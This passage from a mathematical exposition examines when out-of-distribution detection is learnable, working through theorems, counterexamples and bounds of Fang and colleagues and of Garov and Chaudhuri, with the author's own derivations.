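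Every hypothesis space of this kind has the same problem (own derivation). Suppose some detector in H accepts m points. Let A be any non-empty group of these points, and let the ID data be distributed uniformly over A, with the class labels that this detector assigns. Let the OOD data lie on a single one of the remaining points; the learner is not told which. The original detector has no ID error, and by the first assumption some detector in H flags the OOD point, so the lowest ID error and the lowest OOD error are both zero wherever the OOD point is.

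If an algorithm learns detection in the separate space, its average ID error must go to zero as the sample grows, and so must its average OOD error for each possible position of the OOD point. The training data come from A in every case, so the same detector must be right for every position. Since there are only m points, the probability of a mistake on any of them also goes to zero. For a large enough sample, the algorithm therefore sometimes returns a detector that accepts all of A and flags all the other points, so H must contain such a detector.

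This is true for every non-empty A. If one of the m points always belongs to A, the remaining m − 1 points can be labelled in every possible way, so the VC dimension of H is at least m − 1. By the third assumption m can be arbitrarily large, which contradicts a finite VC dimension. The same argument shows that a hypothesis space of VC dimension v that satisfies the first assumption fails if one of its detectors accepts v + 2 points.

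Garov and Chaudhuri attribute the theorem to the limited expressivity of H. More training data does not help, because H does not contain the detector the learner needs.

### The same limit for rankings

Theorem 7 of Fang and colleagues is the counterpart for the AUC. It requires that, for every input, some available ranking function places that input strictly below all others. The relevant VC dimension d belongs to functions of pairs of inputs, which equal 1 if r(x) > r(x′) and 0 otherwise. If d is finite, detection is not learnable under AUC in the separate space once the number of possible inputs is at least

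(28d + 14) log(14d + 7)

With the natural logarithm, this threshold is about 1,467 for d = 10 and about 20,400 for d = 100. Even a picture of eleven black-or-white pixels has 2,048 possible values, more than the threshold for d = 10 (own arithmetic).

A counting argument shows why such a threshold exists (own derivation). Suppose there are m inputs, the ID data are spread evenly over a group A of them, and the OOD data all lie on one input outside A. Some ranking places the OOD point last, so its AUC is 1. By the same reasoning as before, a successful learner must eventually return a ranking that places every point in A above every point outside it.

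There are 2^m − 2 ways to choose A so that neither group is empty. A single ranking works for at most m − 1 of them, one for each place where it can be cut in two, so the number of different rankings must grow almost as fast as 2^m. But when d is finite, Sauer's lemma limits the number of different rankings of m inputs to roughly m^(2d), which is too few for large m. With d = 10, the contradiction already appears at about 130 inputs, so the threshold in the theorem is sufficient but far from the smallest possible.

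### Too little information

Theorem 5 depends on missing detectors, but Garov and Chaudhuri prove in their Theorem 2 that detection in the separate space remains unlearnable even when every subset of the input space is allowed as an acceptance region. Their result also rules out non-uniform learnability.

The proof compares one simple domain with many others that are almost impossible to tell apart from it. In the simple domain, the ID data are uniform on [0, 1] and all OOD data sit at the point 2. In each of the others, the interval has a small hole of width w, the ID probability from the hole sits at the point 3 instead, and all OOD data sit at a single point y inside the hole. The ID and OOD supports are still disjoint, because no ID data remain in the hole.

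If an algorithm stops with probability 1 in the simple domain, there is some number M such that it almost always stops within M draws. The hole can be so much narrower than 1/M that the learner will probably never draw a point that reveals it. With M = 1,000 and a hole of width w = 0.00001, for instance, the chance that all the draws miss the hole is about 99% (own arithmetic). If they all miss, the algorithm receives the same data as in the simple domain and returns the same detector.

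Suppose the algorithm's average risk is at most λ in all of these domains. The rest of the proof derives a lower bound on λ, ignoring small terms that vanish as the hole shrinks:

1. If the OOD data sit at y, accepting y costs α. The algorithm therefore accepts y with probability at most λ/α.
2. The hole could be anywhere, so this limit applies to every y in [0, 1], including when the data actually come from the simple domain.
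3. In the simple domain, the algorithm therefore accepts on average at most a fraction λ/α of the interval, and its ID error is at least 1 − λ/α.
4. This error counts with weight 1 − α, so λ ≥ (1 − α)(1 − λ/α), which simplifies to λ ≥ α(1 − α).

Therefore, no algorithm can have an average risk below α(1 − α) on every domain in the separate space. At α = 0.5 this bound is 0.25, even though every domain has a detector with zero risk.

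Theorem 2 follows by contradiction. If detection were non-uniformly learnable, we could set both the algorithm's tolerance and its failure probability to a third of α(1 − α). Its average risk would then be at most two thirds of α(1 − α), which contradicts the bound.

More data helped in the earlier example with serial numbers because the numbers eventually repeated. In this simple domain, no value repeats, so a detector that accepts only the training examples has an ID error of 1 however large the training set is. To do better, the learner must accept points between its examples, and the OOD data may be at any of those points.

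The single OOD points make the proof easier to follow but are not essential. Garov and Chaudhuri note that the construction can be modified to give every distribution a density. Assumptions about the distance between the supports or the smoothness of the densities do exclude such cases.

### A refuted conjecture

Fang and colleagues had conjectured that, as Garov and Chaudhuri state it, two conditions are enough for OOD detection to be learnable. The first is that the hypothesis space H is learnable in the ordinary supervised sense, which a finite VC dimension guarantees. The second is that, for every domain, H contains a detector that is nearly best on both ID and OOD data, which follows from realizability.

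The domains with holes give a counterexample. Let each detector in H accept the point 3 and all of [0, 1] except one point, which it flags. (The printed version leaves 3 out of the accepted sets and places the simple domain's OOD data at 3 instead of 2, but the argument works once both are corrected.) H has VC dimension 1, because a detector can flag either of two points in the interval but never both. Every domain also has a perfect detector in H. If the OOD data are at y, the detector that flags y catches them all and makes no ID errors, because y lies in the hole.

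Garov and Chaudhuri have shown that detection cannot be learned in these domains when the hypothesis space contains all subsets. A realizable problem that is learnable in a smaller hypothesis space is also learnable in this largest one, so detection cannot be learned in H either.

A direct argument also shows the failure in this H (own derivation). The learner has to flag exactly one point without knowing where in the hole y lies. Even if it chooses at random, only countably many points can have positive probability, and the hole contains uncountably many. Some y therefore has probability zero of being chosen, and if the OOD data sit there, the total risk is α.

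A finite VC dimension does not help here, because every detector in H has zero ID error in every domain, so even knowing the ID errors exactly would give no reason to prefer one detector over another.

However, the condition that Fang and colleagues call compatibility is stricter than the version in the refutation. It requires one detector to be nearly best for every OOD distribution that can accompany the same ID distribution. The counterexample does not meet this condition, because OOD data at two different points of the same hole require different detectors.

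However, a slightly larger hypothesis space is a counterexample to the stricter version as well (own derivation). For every interval within [0, 1], this space contains a detector that flags the interval and accepts the rest of [0, 1] and the point 3. For each hole, one detector therefore flags exactly the hole and is perfect wherever in the hole the OOD data lie. Compatibility holds and the VC dimension is finite, at 2. Detection is still unlearnable because, whatever the sample size, the hole can be too narrow for the learner to find from its sample.

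### The VC dimension of a domain space

Because the VC dimension of the hypothesis space does not determine whether detection is learnable, Garov and Chaudhuri also define a VC dimension for the domain space. A domain space shatters a set S of inputs if, for every subset A of S, it contains a domain where, of the points in S, the ID support includes exactly those in A and the OOD support includes exactly the others. The VC dimension of the domain space is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest set.

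Shattering two inputs, such as a handwritten 7 and a handwritten T, requires four domains. Both inputs are ID in the first and OOD in the second. In the third, the 7 is ID and the T is OOD, and in the fourth, the T is ID and the 7 is OOD. The ordinary definition of shattering, for functions with two values, does not apply directly because a domain can also leave some inputs outside both supports.

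The separate space has infinite VC dimension, because any finite set of points can be divided into ID and OOD points in every possible way. Infinite VC dimension rules out learning in ordinary classification, and it also does so here if the domain space is closed under mass-shifting. A domain space is closed under mass-shifting if, whenever it contains one domain with a given pair of supports, it contains all domains with those supports, however the probability is distributed within them.

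### The no-free-lunch theorem

Garov and Chaudhuri prove in Theorem 1 that detection is not uniformly learnable in a domain space that has infinite VC dimension and is closed under mass-shifting, even if the learner can use any detector. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after a well-known result in ordinary learning theory. Their proof shows that no fixed number of examples is enough.

1. Because the VC dimension is infinite, the domain space shatters some set of 3N points. Choose 2N of them at random for the ID data and leave the other N for the OOD data.
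2. Give each ID point a probability of 1/(2N) under the ID distribution and each OOD point a probability of 1/N under the OOD distribution. Closure under mass-shifting ensures that the space contains this domain. (If the supports include other points, these can share an arbitrarily small remainder of the probability.)
3. The learner draws N examples and sees k different points, where k is at most N. At least N of the 2N ID points remain unseen, along with all N OOD points.
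4. All sets of 2N points that include the observed ones are equally likely to be the ID set. Every unseen point therefore has the same probability of being ID, and the learner has no reason to treat one differently from another.
5. If the learner accepts all unseen points, it accepts all OOD data, which costs α. If it flags them all, it loses the unseen ID data, which costs (1 − α)(2N − k)/(2N), or at least (1 − α)/2. If it accepts some and flags others, its average risk lies between these two values.

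The average risk over the random choice of domain is therefore at least

min{α, (1 − α)/2}

and at least one domain must have a risk this high. Since N was arbitrary, no fixed sample size is enough.

For N = 100, there are 200 ID points and 100 OOD points. The learner sees about 79 different ID points on average, leaving about 121 unseen. At α = 0.5, flagging every unseen point as OOD gives an average total risk of about 0.30, compared with 0.5 for accepting them all. At α = 0.1, flagging them gives a risk of about 0.55, compared with 0.1 for accepting them (own arithmetic).

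The table compares the two lower bounds with the risks of two detectors that ignore the training data.

| OOD share α | Bound for the separate space, α(1 − α) | No-free-lunch bound | Accept everything | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

At α = 0.1, the no-free-lunch bound equals the risk of accepting everything, so no algorithm with a fixed sample size can guarantee a lower risk. At α = 0.5, the gap between the bounds and the risks of the trivial detectors comes from the proofs, not from the problem itself (own derivation).

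In the no-free-lunch proof, one can put the ID data on 10N of 11N points. The learner then sees at most a tenth of them, and the bound becomes the smaller of α and 0.9(1 − α). In the proof for the separate space, one can also count the ID error in the domains with holes. If the learner accepts a fraction p of the interval on average, its risk averaged over the positions of the OOD point is about αp + (1 − α)(1 − p), which is at least the smaller of α and 1 − α. In both cases, one can bring the worst-case risk arbitrarily close to that of the better trivial detector.

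The no-free-lunch theorem rules out only a single sample size that works for all domains, so non-uniform learning may still be possible, as it is in the serial-number example. Theorem 2 rules out non-uniform learning as well.

The no-free-lunch theorem would be false if closure under mass-shifting were simply dropped, as the following example shows (own arithmetic). Suppose the inputs are whole numbers, the ID support can be any set of them, and the OOD data lie on the rest. Suppose also that the ID probability of each number k in the support must be proportional to 2^(−k). The VC dimension is still infinite, but the few smallest numbers in the support always have most of the ID probability. A learner that accepts only numbers it has seen makes no OOD error, and its average ID error after 100 draws is below 4% for every possible support. Detection is uniformly learnable here because the numbers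 the learner has not seen carry little ID probability.

The theorem as stated also does not cover distributions with densities, because they cannot concentrate probability on single points. Garov and Chaudhuri therefore prove a general version that replaces the points with small disjoint regions. This version holds if the domain space allows nearly all of the ID and OOD probability to be distributed freely over such regions.

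### A small VC dimension does not guarantee learning

The domains with holes show that the converse of the no-free-lunch theorem is false. Each domain's OOD data sit on a single point, but shattering two points would require a domain with both in its OOD support. The domain space therefore has VC dimension 1, yet detection is not even non-uniformly learnable.

This VC dimension is small only because the OOD supports are small. It does not reflect how many ID supports are possible, or that the single OOD point can be anywhere in the interval. One might therefore compute the VC dimensions of the ID supports and the OOD supports separately, treating each as an ordinary class of sets. For the domains with holes, these dimensions are 2 and 1, respectively.

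Garov and Chaudhuri show that even a value of 1 for both does not guarantee uniform learnability. In their example, the ID support is every positive whole number except m, and all OOD data are at m. Nearly all of the ID probability is spread evenly over the numbers from 1 to 2N other than m. A learner with N − 1 examples has not seen at least half of this probability, and it cannot tell which unseen number is m. The lower bound is again min{α, (1 − α)/2}. Since N can be any number, no single sample size works for every case. A learner that accepts only what it has seen would still succeed non-uniformly (own derivation).

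They obtain a positive result when the ID supports have VC dimension 1, but it requires additional assumptions. The ID and OOD supports must be disjoint, and the domain space must contain one ID support to which no OOD distribution in any domain assigns any probability. The learner also needs access to an oracle that answers certain questions about which pairs of points can occur together in a domain. Under these assumptions, (1/ε) ln(1/δ) examples are enough.

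In a simple case, the ID support is [0, t] for some unknown t ≥ 1, and the OOD data lie above t. The interval [0, 1] is then safe in every domain. A learner that accepts everything up to its largest training example never accepts OOD data, and about 60 examples keep its ID error below 5% with 95% probability (own arithmetic). In the example with one missing whole number, no support is safe, because every number is the OOD point in some domain.

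### What the theorems do not show about a single domain

All these theorems concern a set of domains, and their proofs show that each algorithm fails on some domain in the set, which may differ between algorithms. No single domain with disjoint supports can make every algorithm fail, because an algorithm that always returns the perfect detector for that domain succeeds without any data. Such theorems therefore cannot show that telling letters from digits is impossible, only that no algorithm has a guarantee for every domain in a larger set.

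For example, suppose a learner accepts everything between its smallest and largest training examples. If the ID data are uniform on [0, 1] and the OOD data are at 2, its OOD error is zero and its average ID error with 99 examples is 0.02. If the interval instead has a very narrow hole that contains the OOD data, the same learner will almost certainly accept all the OOD data (own arithmetic). The learner could not have determined from its training sample that it was in the first domain and not the second. A guarantee would need an assumption that excludes the second domain, such as a minimum distance between ID and OOD data.

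A practitioner may have good reasons to think that such holes do not occur, and Garov and Chaudhuri point out that in practice no adversary chooses the domain to suit the algorithm's weaknesses. But the no-free-lunch bound is an average over randomly chosen domains, so it applies even without an adversary, provided that the domains come from the family in the proof. Whether real domains resemble that family is an empirical question.

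## Compatibility and realizability

The positive results of Fang and colleagues rest mainly on two conditions. Compatibility requires that, for given ID data, a single detector suits all the OOD data that might accompany it. Realizability requires every domain to have a perfect detector. The domains with holes show that both conditions together with a finite VC dimension are not enough for learnability. The theorems in this section therefore also require either that the list of possible ID distributions is finite or that ID and OOD data together cover the whole input space at a bounded density.

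### One detector for all OOD data

The linear condition looks at one domain at a time. According to Lemma 4 of Fang and colleagues, it holds exactly when, for every domain and every ε > 0, H contains a detector whose ID and OOD errors are both close to their minimum. Compatibility demands more. For every ID distribution in the domain space and every ε > 0, H must contain a detector h* such that

Rᵢₙ(h*) ≤ inf Rᵢₙ(h) + ε and Rₒᵤₜ(h*) ≤ inf Rₒᵤₜ(h) + ε

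for every OOD distribution that may accompany that ID distribution. Under the linear condition, h* may depend on the OOD distribution. Under compatibility it may not, because the learner does not see the OOD data.

Suppose a digit reader may be given either letters or musical notes, and H contains two detectors. Both accept all digits, but one flags only letters and the other only notes. Each domain has a perfect detector, so the linear condition and realizability both hold. Compatibility fails because each detector misses all OOD data in one domain. If we add a third detector that flags both letters and notes, compatibility holds.

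Like learnability, compatibility is relative to H, so it also holds trivially if H contains only the detector that flags letters.

### A finite list of ID distributions

Theorem 11 of Fang and colleagues concerns the finite-ID-distribution space with a bounded set of inputs. It states that detection is learnable there if and only if compatibility holds, and that the excess risk can then fall at the rate

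O(1/√(n^(1−θ)))

for any θ between 0 and 1. This is slightly slower than 1/√n. To reduce such a bound by a factor of ten, the learner needs somewhat more than a hundred times as much data (own arithmetic).

The proof that compatibility is sufficient has two parts. The first part assumes a single ID distribution and uses an algorithm like the one for Theorem 2, which ignores the content of the examples and returns a detector prepared in advance. Compatibility now guarantees that this detector is nearly best for all the possible OOD distributions.

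In the second part, there are m ID distributions. The algorithm stores one reference sample from each and compares the training sample with all of them using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that can be estimated from samples. It then returns the detector prepared for the closest match. Because there are finitely many distributions, there is a smallest distance c between any two of them. As the training sample grows, its distance from the distribution it was drawn from shrinks well below c, and the algorithm almost always picks the right distribution.

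So the learner only has to identify which listed distribution produced its sample, and the rate in the theorem measures how quickly it can do this. The rate is pessimistic because the proof bounds the probability of a wrong match with Markov's inequality. Sharper inequalities show that this probability falls exponentially with n. Since the prepared detectors can be arbitrarily close to optimal, the excess risk can fall exponentially too (own derivation).

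For example, suppose two listed distributions differ only in the proportion of digits that are zeros, 50% in one and 60% in the other. A learner that chooses the second when more than 55% of its examples are zeros, and the first otherwise, picks the wrong distribution about 16% of the time with 100 examples and less than 0.1% of the time with 1,000 (own arithmetic). It needs no examples to learn what a zero looks like, because it already knows both distributions completely.

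Fang and colleagues justify this setting by the small number of ID datasets in use, such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), but the argument is weak. A dataset is only a sample from a distribution, whereas the algorithm in the proof needs a detector that is nearly optimal for the distribution itself, against all the OOD data that may accompany it. Anyone who can prepare such a detector for digits has already solved the detection problem for them. The algorithm then only has to learn whether the training data are digits or photographs, and one image is usually enough for that.

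The finite list is also why compatibility is sufficient here but not for the domains with holes. Compatibility ensures that the learner can act well once it knows the ID distribution, but not that it can identify that distribution from a sample. With infinitely many holes of ever smaller width, the distance c is zero.

### A gap in the converse

The other half of Theorem 11 states that detection is unlearnable without compatibility. The printed proof finds a training sample for which the algorithm's answer is good in one domain, then assumes that this answer is good in every domain with the same ID distribution. But different OOD distributions may require different samples.

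Compatibility can be proved when each ID distribution has only m possible OOD distributions (own derivation). The ID excess and the m OOD excesses each average at most ε(n) over samples, so their sum averages at most (m + 1)ε(n). Some sample must therefore produce a detector whose excesses are all at most (m + 1)ε(n). This bound goes to zero as n grows, which gives compatibility.

The statement is false with infinitely many OOD distributions, as the following counterexample shows (own derivation). The ID data are uniform on [0, 1], and all OOD data sit at one of infinitely many points p₁, p₂, p₃, … between 2 and 3. For each k, H contains a detector that accepts [0, 1] and the point pₖ and flags everything else. Every detector in H fails completely in one domain, so compatibility does not hold. However, the learner can divide [0, 1] into n equal parts and return the kth detector if its first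 training example falls in the kth part. The probability that this detector accepts the OOD data is at most 1/n wherever they are, so detection is learnable.

The learner succeeds here by using the training sample as a source of random numbers. If algorithms may randomize, the correct condition for a finite list is that each ID distribution has some random choice of detector whose average excess is small on every domain. Compatibility is the special case in which the choice is not random. The gap does not affect the positive half of the theorem.

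### Data that fill the space

In the density-based space, the learner no longer has a list of ID distributions. Instead it knows a finite measure μ, which assigns a volume to each region of the input space. This could be ordinary area on a bounded part of the plane, for example. If fᵢₙ and fₒᵤₜ are the densities of the ID and OOD data with respect to μ, every domain must satisfy

1/b ≤ ½ fᵢₙ(x) + ½ fₒᵤₜ(x) ≤ b

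throughout the support of μ, for the same constant b. The equal weights have nothing to do with the OOD share α, which can still take any value.

The lower bound means that every region contains ID or OOD data, and realizability means that the two do not overlap. Together, these assumptions divide the whole space into an ID region and an OOD region. A learner that finds the ID region has therefore also found the OOD region, even though it has never seen OOD data.

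Realizability therefore implies compatibility in this space (own derivation). If two domains have the same ID distribution, they have the same ID region and, up to a set of volume zero, the same OOD region. A detector that is perfect in one domain is then perfect in the other. This does not contradict the example with letters and musical notes, because one domain there lacks the notes and the other lacks the letters. Neither domain fills the space, so no density-based space whose measure covers all three kinds of input contains either of them.

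The upper bound excludes domains with narrow holes. Where only OOD data occur, their density is at most 2b, so they must occupy a volume of at least 1/(2b). If the total volume is 1 and b = 2, that is a quarter of the space. The density of data at a single point, or in a hole that shrinks as the sample grows, would exceed any fixed bound.

### Choosing the smallest region

These assumptions suggest a simple method for the case of one ID class. Among all detectors in H that make no errors on the training sample, the learner chooses the one whose accepted region has the smallest volume under μ. Let A be the true ID region and B the region that the chosen detector accepts, and suppose the ID error of this detector is at most ε. Its OOD error is then at most b²ε, for the following reasons (own derivation):

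1. The part of A outside B contains at most a fraction ε of the ID data. The ID density in A is at least 2/b, so this part has a volume of at most εb/2.
2. The perfect detector accepts A and makes no errors on the sample, so it was one of the candidates. The volume of B is therefore at most that of A.
3. It follows that the part of B outside A has at most the volume of the part of A outside B, which is εb/2.
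4. The OOD density is at most 2b, so the part of B outside A contains at most 2b · εb/2 = b²ε of the OOD data.

When H has finite VC dimension, any detector that makes no errors on a large sample is likely to have a small ID error. So ε goes to zero as n grows, at a rate that does not depend on the domain. The OOD error then goes to zero too.

How useful this is depends on b. The table assumes a total volume of 1 (own arithmetic).

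| b | Smallest share of the space that ID data can occupy | Bound on the OOD error if the ID error is 1% | ID error needed for a bound of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 5% |
| 2 | 25% | 4% | 1.25% |
| 5 | 10% | 25% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 5% | 100% | 0.05% |

With an ID error of 0.01, the bound is 0.04 for b = 2, but for b = 10 it is 1, which is uninformative. For images, b would be far larger if μ gave all pixel patterns equal weight. If digits made up a millionth of all patterns, b would have to be at least 500,000, and bounding the OOD error at 5% would require an ID error of about 2 in 10 trillion (own arithmetic).

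The factor b² is pessimistic partly because it divides the highest possible OOD density, 2b, by the lowest possible ID density, 2/b, and both limits are set by the same constant. If ID data are concentrated in a small region and OOD data are spread thinly over the rest, the actual ratio is well below 1, and the OOD error is smaller than the ID error. The method does worst when OOD data are concentrated where the chosen detector is likely to make errors, for instance next to a part of the ID region where examples are rare.

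The argument also depends on the assumption that no region is empty. Suppose two detectors accept the whole ID region, but the first also accepts an empty region of volume 0.2 and the second also accepts an OOD region of volume 0.1. The first detector is perfect, but the learner chooses the second because it accepts less volume, however much training data is available (own derivation).

### The general theorems

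Theorem 12 of Fang and colleagues extends the result to several ID classes. Detection is learnable in the density-based space if μ is finite, realizability holds and H has a finite Natarajan dimension, a counterpart of the VC dimension for functions with more than two labels. The rate is the same as in Theorem 11.

The algorithm in the proof approximates the one above by estimating volumes from n reference points drawn from μ. It treats all of these points as OOD data and, among the detectors that classify the whole training sample correctly, chooses the one that flags the most of them. The share of reference points that a detector accepts is the estimate of its volume. Some reference points lie in the ID region and should be accepted, but this does little harm because fitting the training sample takes precedence. The constants in the proof grow with the square of b.

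The rate is slow because the learner estimates volumes from random reference points, and an estimate from n points has an error of about 1/√n. In ordinary learning with a perfect function available, the error falls at about 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor. A learner that can compute volumes under μ exactly keeps this faster rate for its ID error and, by the bound above, for its OOD error (own derivation).

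Theorem 13 gives the corresponding result for the AUC, assuming the ranking version of realizability. The proof turns ranking into detection by choosing a ranking function and a threshold together. Every training example must score above the threshold, and as many reference points as possible must score at or below it. An ID input then outranks an OOD input whenever the ID input is above the threshold and the OOD input is not. If 99% of the ID data are above the threshold and 96% of the OOD data are at or below it, the AUC is at least 0.99 × 0.96, or about 0.95 (own arithmetic).

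The theorem needs three additional technical assumptions. First, as in Theorem 7, for every input, some available ranking function must rank it strictly below all others. Second, for every value that an available ranking function takes, the constant function with that value must also be available. Third, comparisons between the values of two ranking functions at two inputs must form a class of finite VC dimension. Fang and colleagues show that sufficiently wide networks satisfy all three assumptions on a bounded input space.

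### When realizability is also necessary

Theorem 12 leaves open whether a weaker assumption than realizability would do. For common neural-network detectors with one ID class, the answer in the density-based space is no. Theorem 16 of Fang and colleagues states that the following are equivalent for these detectors, provided that μ is finite and H contains a detector with the lowest possible risk for every domain:

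- Detection is learnable.
- The linear condition holds.
- Realizability holds.
- Compatibility holds.

The theorem covers the same network-based and score-based detectors as Theorem 18, for which the lowest ID error and the lowest OOD error are both zero. If detection is learnable, the linear condition holds, so the lowest total risk is also zero. Some detector achieves this risk, so realizability holds. Conversely, if realizability holds, detection is learnable by Theorem 12 because these networks have a finite VC dimension.

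The printed proof repeats the faulty step from Theorem 11 to add compatibility to the list of equivalent conditions. The equivalence still holds because realizability directly implies compatibility in this space, as shown above. The assumption that a best detector exists can also be dropped under Garov and Chaudhuri's definition of realizability, which requires only risks arbitrarily close to zero. The volume argument still works if the learner compares its candidates with a nearly perfect detector instead of a perfect one (own derivation).

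The equivalence makes learnability a very strict standard. Detection can fail it even when H contains a detector that few practitioners would consider a failure. Suppose the ID data are spread evenly over a disc and the OOD data over the rest of a square. A fully connected network of a given size with ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, can only accept regions with a limited number of straight edges. No detector in H can match the disc exactly, so detection is not learnable. But if the network can represent a 20-sided polygon inscribed in the disc, accepting only that polygon gives an OOD error of zero and an ID error of 1.6% (own arithmetic).

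### A weaker chain for rankings

Fang and colleagues prove no such equivalence for rankings. In Theorem 17, they show only that, for network-based rankings in the density-based space, realizability implies learnability, and learnability implies the linear condition for AUC. They leave a stronger necessary condition to future work and suggest that it could lead to an equivalence.

A stronger condition might close the gap between learnability and the linear condition, but realizability would still not be necessary for learnability (own derivation). One example is a domain space that contains only the earlier pair of distributions, with ID data on [0, 2] and OOD data on [1, 3]. Their equal mixture has a density of at least ¼ on [0, 3], so this is a density-based space with b = 4. Ranking lower numbers higher gives the best possible AUC, 0.875, and a network can do this without training data.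 Detection is therefore learnable under AUC even though no ranking is perfect.

The converse of the second implication also fails. Let the ID data be uniform on [0, 1] in one domain, with an OOD density of 2x. In a sequence of other domains, the ID density is tilted slightly away from uniform, by less in each successive domain, and the OOD density is 2(1 − x). Each ID distribution has only one OOD distribution, so the linear condition for AUC holds trivially. The best AUC is about 2/3 in every domain, but achieving it requires ranking low numbers as more likely to be ID in the first domain and less likely in the others. When the tilt is too small to notice, any ranking's AUCs in the first domain and the tilted one add up to about 1, so at least one of them falls short of the best by about 1/6 or more. Detection is therefore not learnable (own derivation).

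Realizability does become necessary for rankings when the domain space is rich enough. Theorem 10 of Fang and colleagues shows this for the separate space when the number of possible inputs is finite and every input can be ranked below all others. Realizability is also sufficient there, because it guarantees a ranking that places all the inputs seen in training above all the others, and with finitely many inputs, the learner eventually sees nearly all the ID data. For example, there are 2,048 possible pictures of eleven black-or-white pixels, so after 100,000 draws the unseen share of the ID data averages at most 0.75% (own arithmetic).

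### Can one check realizability?

The learner cannot reliably check realizability from its training sample, because realizability depends on OOD data that the sample does not contain. Suppose the ID data are uniform on [0, 2], the OOD data are uniform on either [1, 3] or [3, 4], and H contains all intervals. A perfect detector exists in the second case but not in the first, where the ID and OOD data overlap. The training samples have the same distribution in both cases, so any test based on them returns "realizable" with the same probability p. The test is wrong with probability p in the first case and 1 − p in the second. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever the sample size, as they would for a coin toss (own derivation).

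ID data can sometimes refute realizability but can never confirm it. If there are several ID classes and even the best detector in H confuses some of them, realizability fails whatever the OOD data look like. The learner can detect this from its sample, because a finite Natarajan dimension makes the ID errors of all detectors in H easy to estimate.

In the density-based space, ID data can show that realizability fails, even with one class (own derivation). Wherever the ID density is positive but below 2/b, the lower bound on the mixture requires some OOD data too, so the two overlap. For example, let μ be length on [0, 1], let b be 2 and let the ID density be 2x. Below x = ½, the ID density is less than 2/b = 1, so OOD data must make up the difference. Realizability in this space therefore requires the ID density to drop abruptly from at least 2/b to zero at the edge of the ID region. A density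 that tapers off gradually, as a bell curve does, violates either realizability or the density bounds, so smooth densities need other assumptions.

In practice, realizability has to be justified by knowledge of the subject. It is plausible that no image is both a digit and a musical note, but not that no image is both a digit and a letter, since a handwritten zero can look exactly like a capital O. Even when the ID and OOD supports are disjoint, realizability can fail for a particular network, as it does for the disc. Garov and Chaudhuri avoid this failure by allowing every subset as an acceptance region, but they then lose the finite VC dimension that Theorems 12 and 13 depend on.

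### Guarantees without realizability

Some guarantees do not require a perfect detector. The positive half of Theorem 11 requires only compatibility, and knowing α can make even overlapping domains learnable, as in the earlier example.

A version of the volume argument also covers detectors that are good but not perfect (own derivation). Suppose that, for every domain, H contains a detector with an ID error of at most t and an OOD error of at most η. The learner chooses the detector that accepts the least volume among those whose ID error appears from the sample to be at most t. Let G be the region that the good detector accepts, B the region that the learner's choice accepts, and ε the ID error of that choice.

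B has at most the volume of G, so the part of B outside G is no larger than the part of G outside B. That second part contains at most a fraction ε of the ID data, because the chosen detector flags it, and at most a fraction η of the OOD data, because the good detector accepts it. Since the equal mixture has a density of at least 1/b, the volume of this part is at most b(ε + η)/2. The OOD density is at most 2b, so the part of B outside G contains at most b²(ε + η) of the OOD data. The part of B inside G contains at most η. Altogether,

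Rₒᵤₜ ≤ η + b²(ε + η)

When η = 0, this reduces to the earlier bound. With b = 2, ε = 0.02 and η = 0.001, the OOD error is at most 8.5% (own arithmetic). The bound holds even if ID and OOD data overlap, as long as some detector in H makes few errors of either kind. It does not imply learnability, because the errors may not approach their lowest possible values as the sample grows.

For the disc, this is more informative than Theorem 16. If the disc covers half of the square, b is 1, and the inscribed polygon has an OOD error of zero. A learner that tolerates an ID error of 2% is then guaranteed an OOD error of at most 2%, even though the problem counts as unlearnable (own arithmetic).

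## Distance, smoothness and convexity

The positive results so far require either a finite list of ID distributions or data that fill the whole input space. Garov and Chaudhuri require neither. They narrow the separate space, here in d dimensions, with three kinds of assumptions: a minimum distance between the supports, smooth densities, and a convex ID support.

### Accepting what no possible domain rules out

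Most of their learners are versions of one procedure. Given a training sample S, the learner lists every domain whose ID support contains all of S. It then accepts only the inputs that lie outside the OOD support of every domain on the list.

Suppose there are three possible domains. In the first, digits are ID and letters are OOD. In the second, digits and letters are ID and musical notes are OOD. In the third, letters are ID and digits are OOD. A sample of digits rules out the third domain, so the detector flags letters and notes. If the second domain is the true one, the detector wrongly flags letters until the sample contains one. Only the second domain then remains possible, and the detector flags only notes.

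This procedure always has zero OOD error, even with a single training example. The training data come from the ID support of the true domain, so the true domain is always on the list, and the detector flags all of that domain's OOD support. Garov and Chaudhuri call the procedure "maximal" because a detector that accepted any larger region would risk OOD errors in some domain on the list.

The ID error shrinks only if the sample rules out enough domains. In the separate space, the sample rules out too few because the OOD data may lie at any point outside the sample, so the procedure accepts only the training examples.

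According to Garov and Chaudhuri's Proposition 1, detection is non-uniformly learnable if the procedure's ID error goes to zero on every domain. As in the serial-number example, the learner can use fresh ID examples to decide when to stop. Suppose the target is an ID error of at most 5% with 95% probability. The learner can keep adding training data until its detector flags at most 2.5% of a fresh ID test sample. If the first test uses about 590 examples and each later test uses about 111 more than the one before, the probability of ever stopping too early is below 5% (own arithmetic).

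### A gap between ID and OOD data

In far-OOD detection, the ID and OOD supports are more than a distance τ apart, and the learner knows τ. Every training example belongs to the ID support, so the ball of radius τ around it contains no OOD data. Garov and Chaudhuri's learner classifies a point as ID if it lies in at least one of these balls.

In the space of all such domains, the general procedure accepts exactly this region (own derivation). If a point is further than τ from every training example, some domain has ID data consisting of just those examples and OOD data lying at that point.

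The space can be divided into cubic cells with diagonal τ. Once a training example falls into a cell, the ball around that example covers the whole cell. Nearly all the ID data lie in a bounded region, which meets only finitely many cells, and every cell with positive ID probability eventually receives an example. The ID error therefore goes to zero, and detection is non-uniformly learnable (Theorem 3).

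The number of cells depends on how widely the ID data are spread. If the learner knows that the ID support has diameter at most R, even without knowing where the support lies, the same limit on the number of cells, and therefore on the sample size, applies to all such distributions. Detection is then uniformly learnable (Theorem 5).

Without the bound R, uniform learning fails (Theorem 4). The ID data can be spread over any number of points spaced 2τ apart, with the OOD data on other such points. Each ball then covers only one point, so by the no-free-lunch theorem, no fixed sample size is enough.

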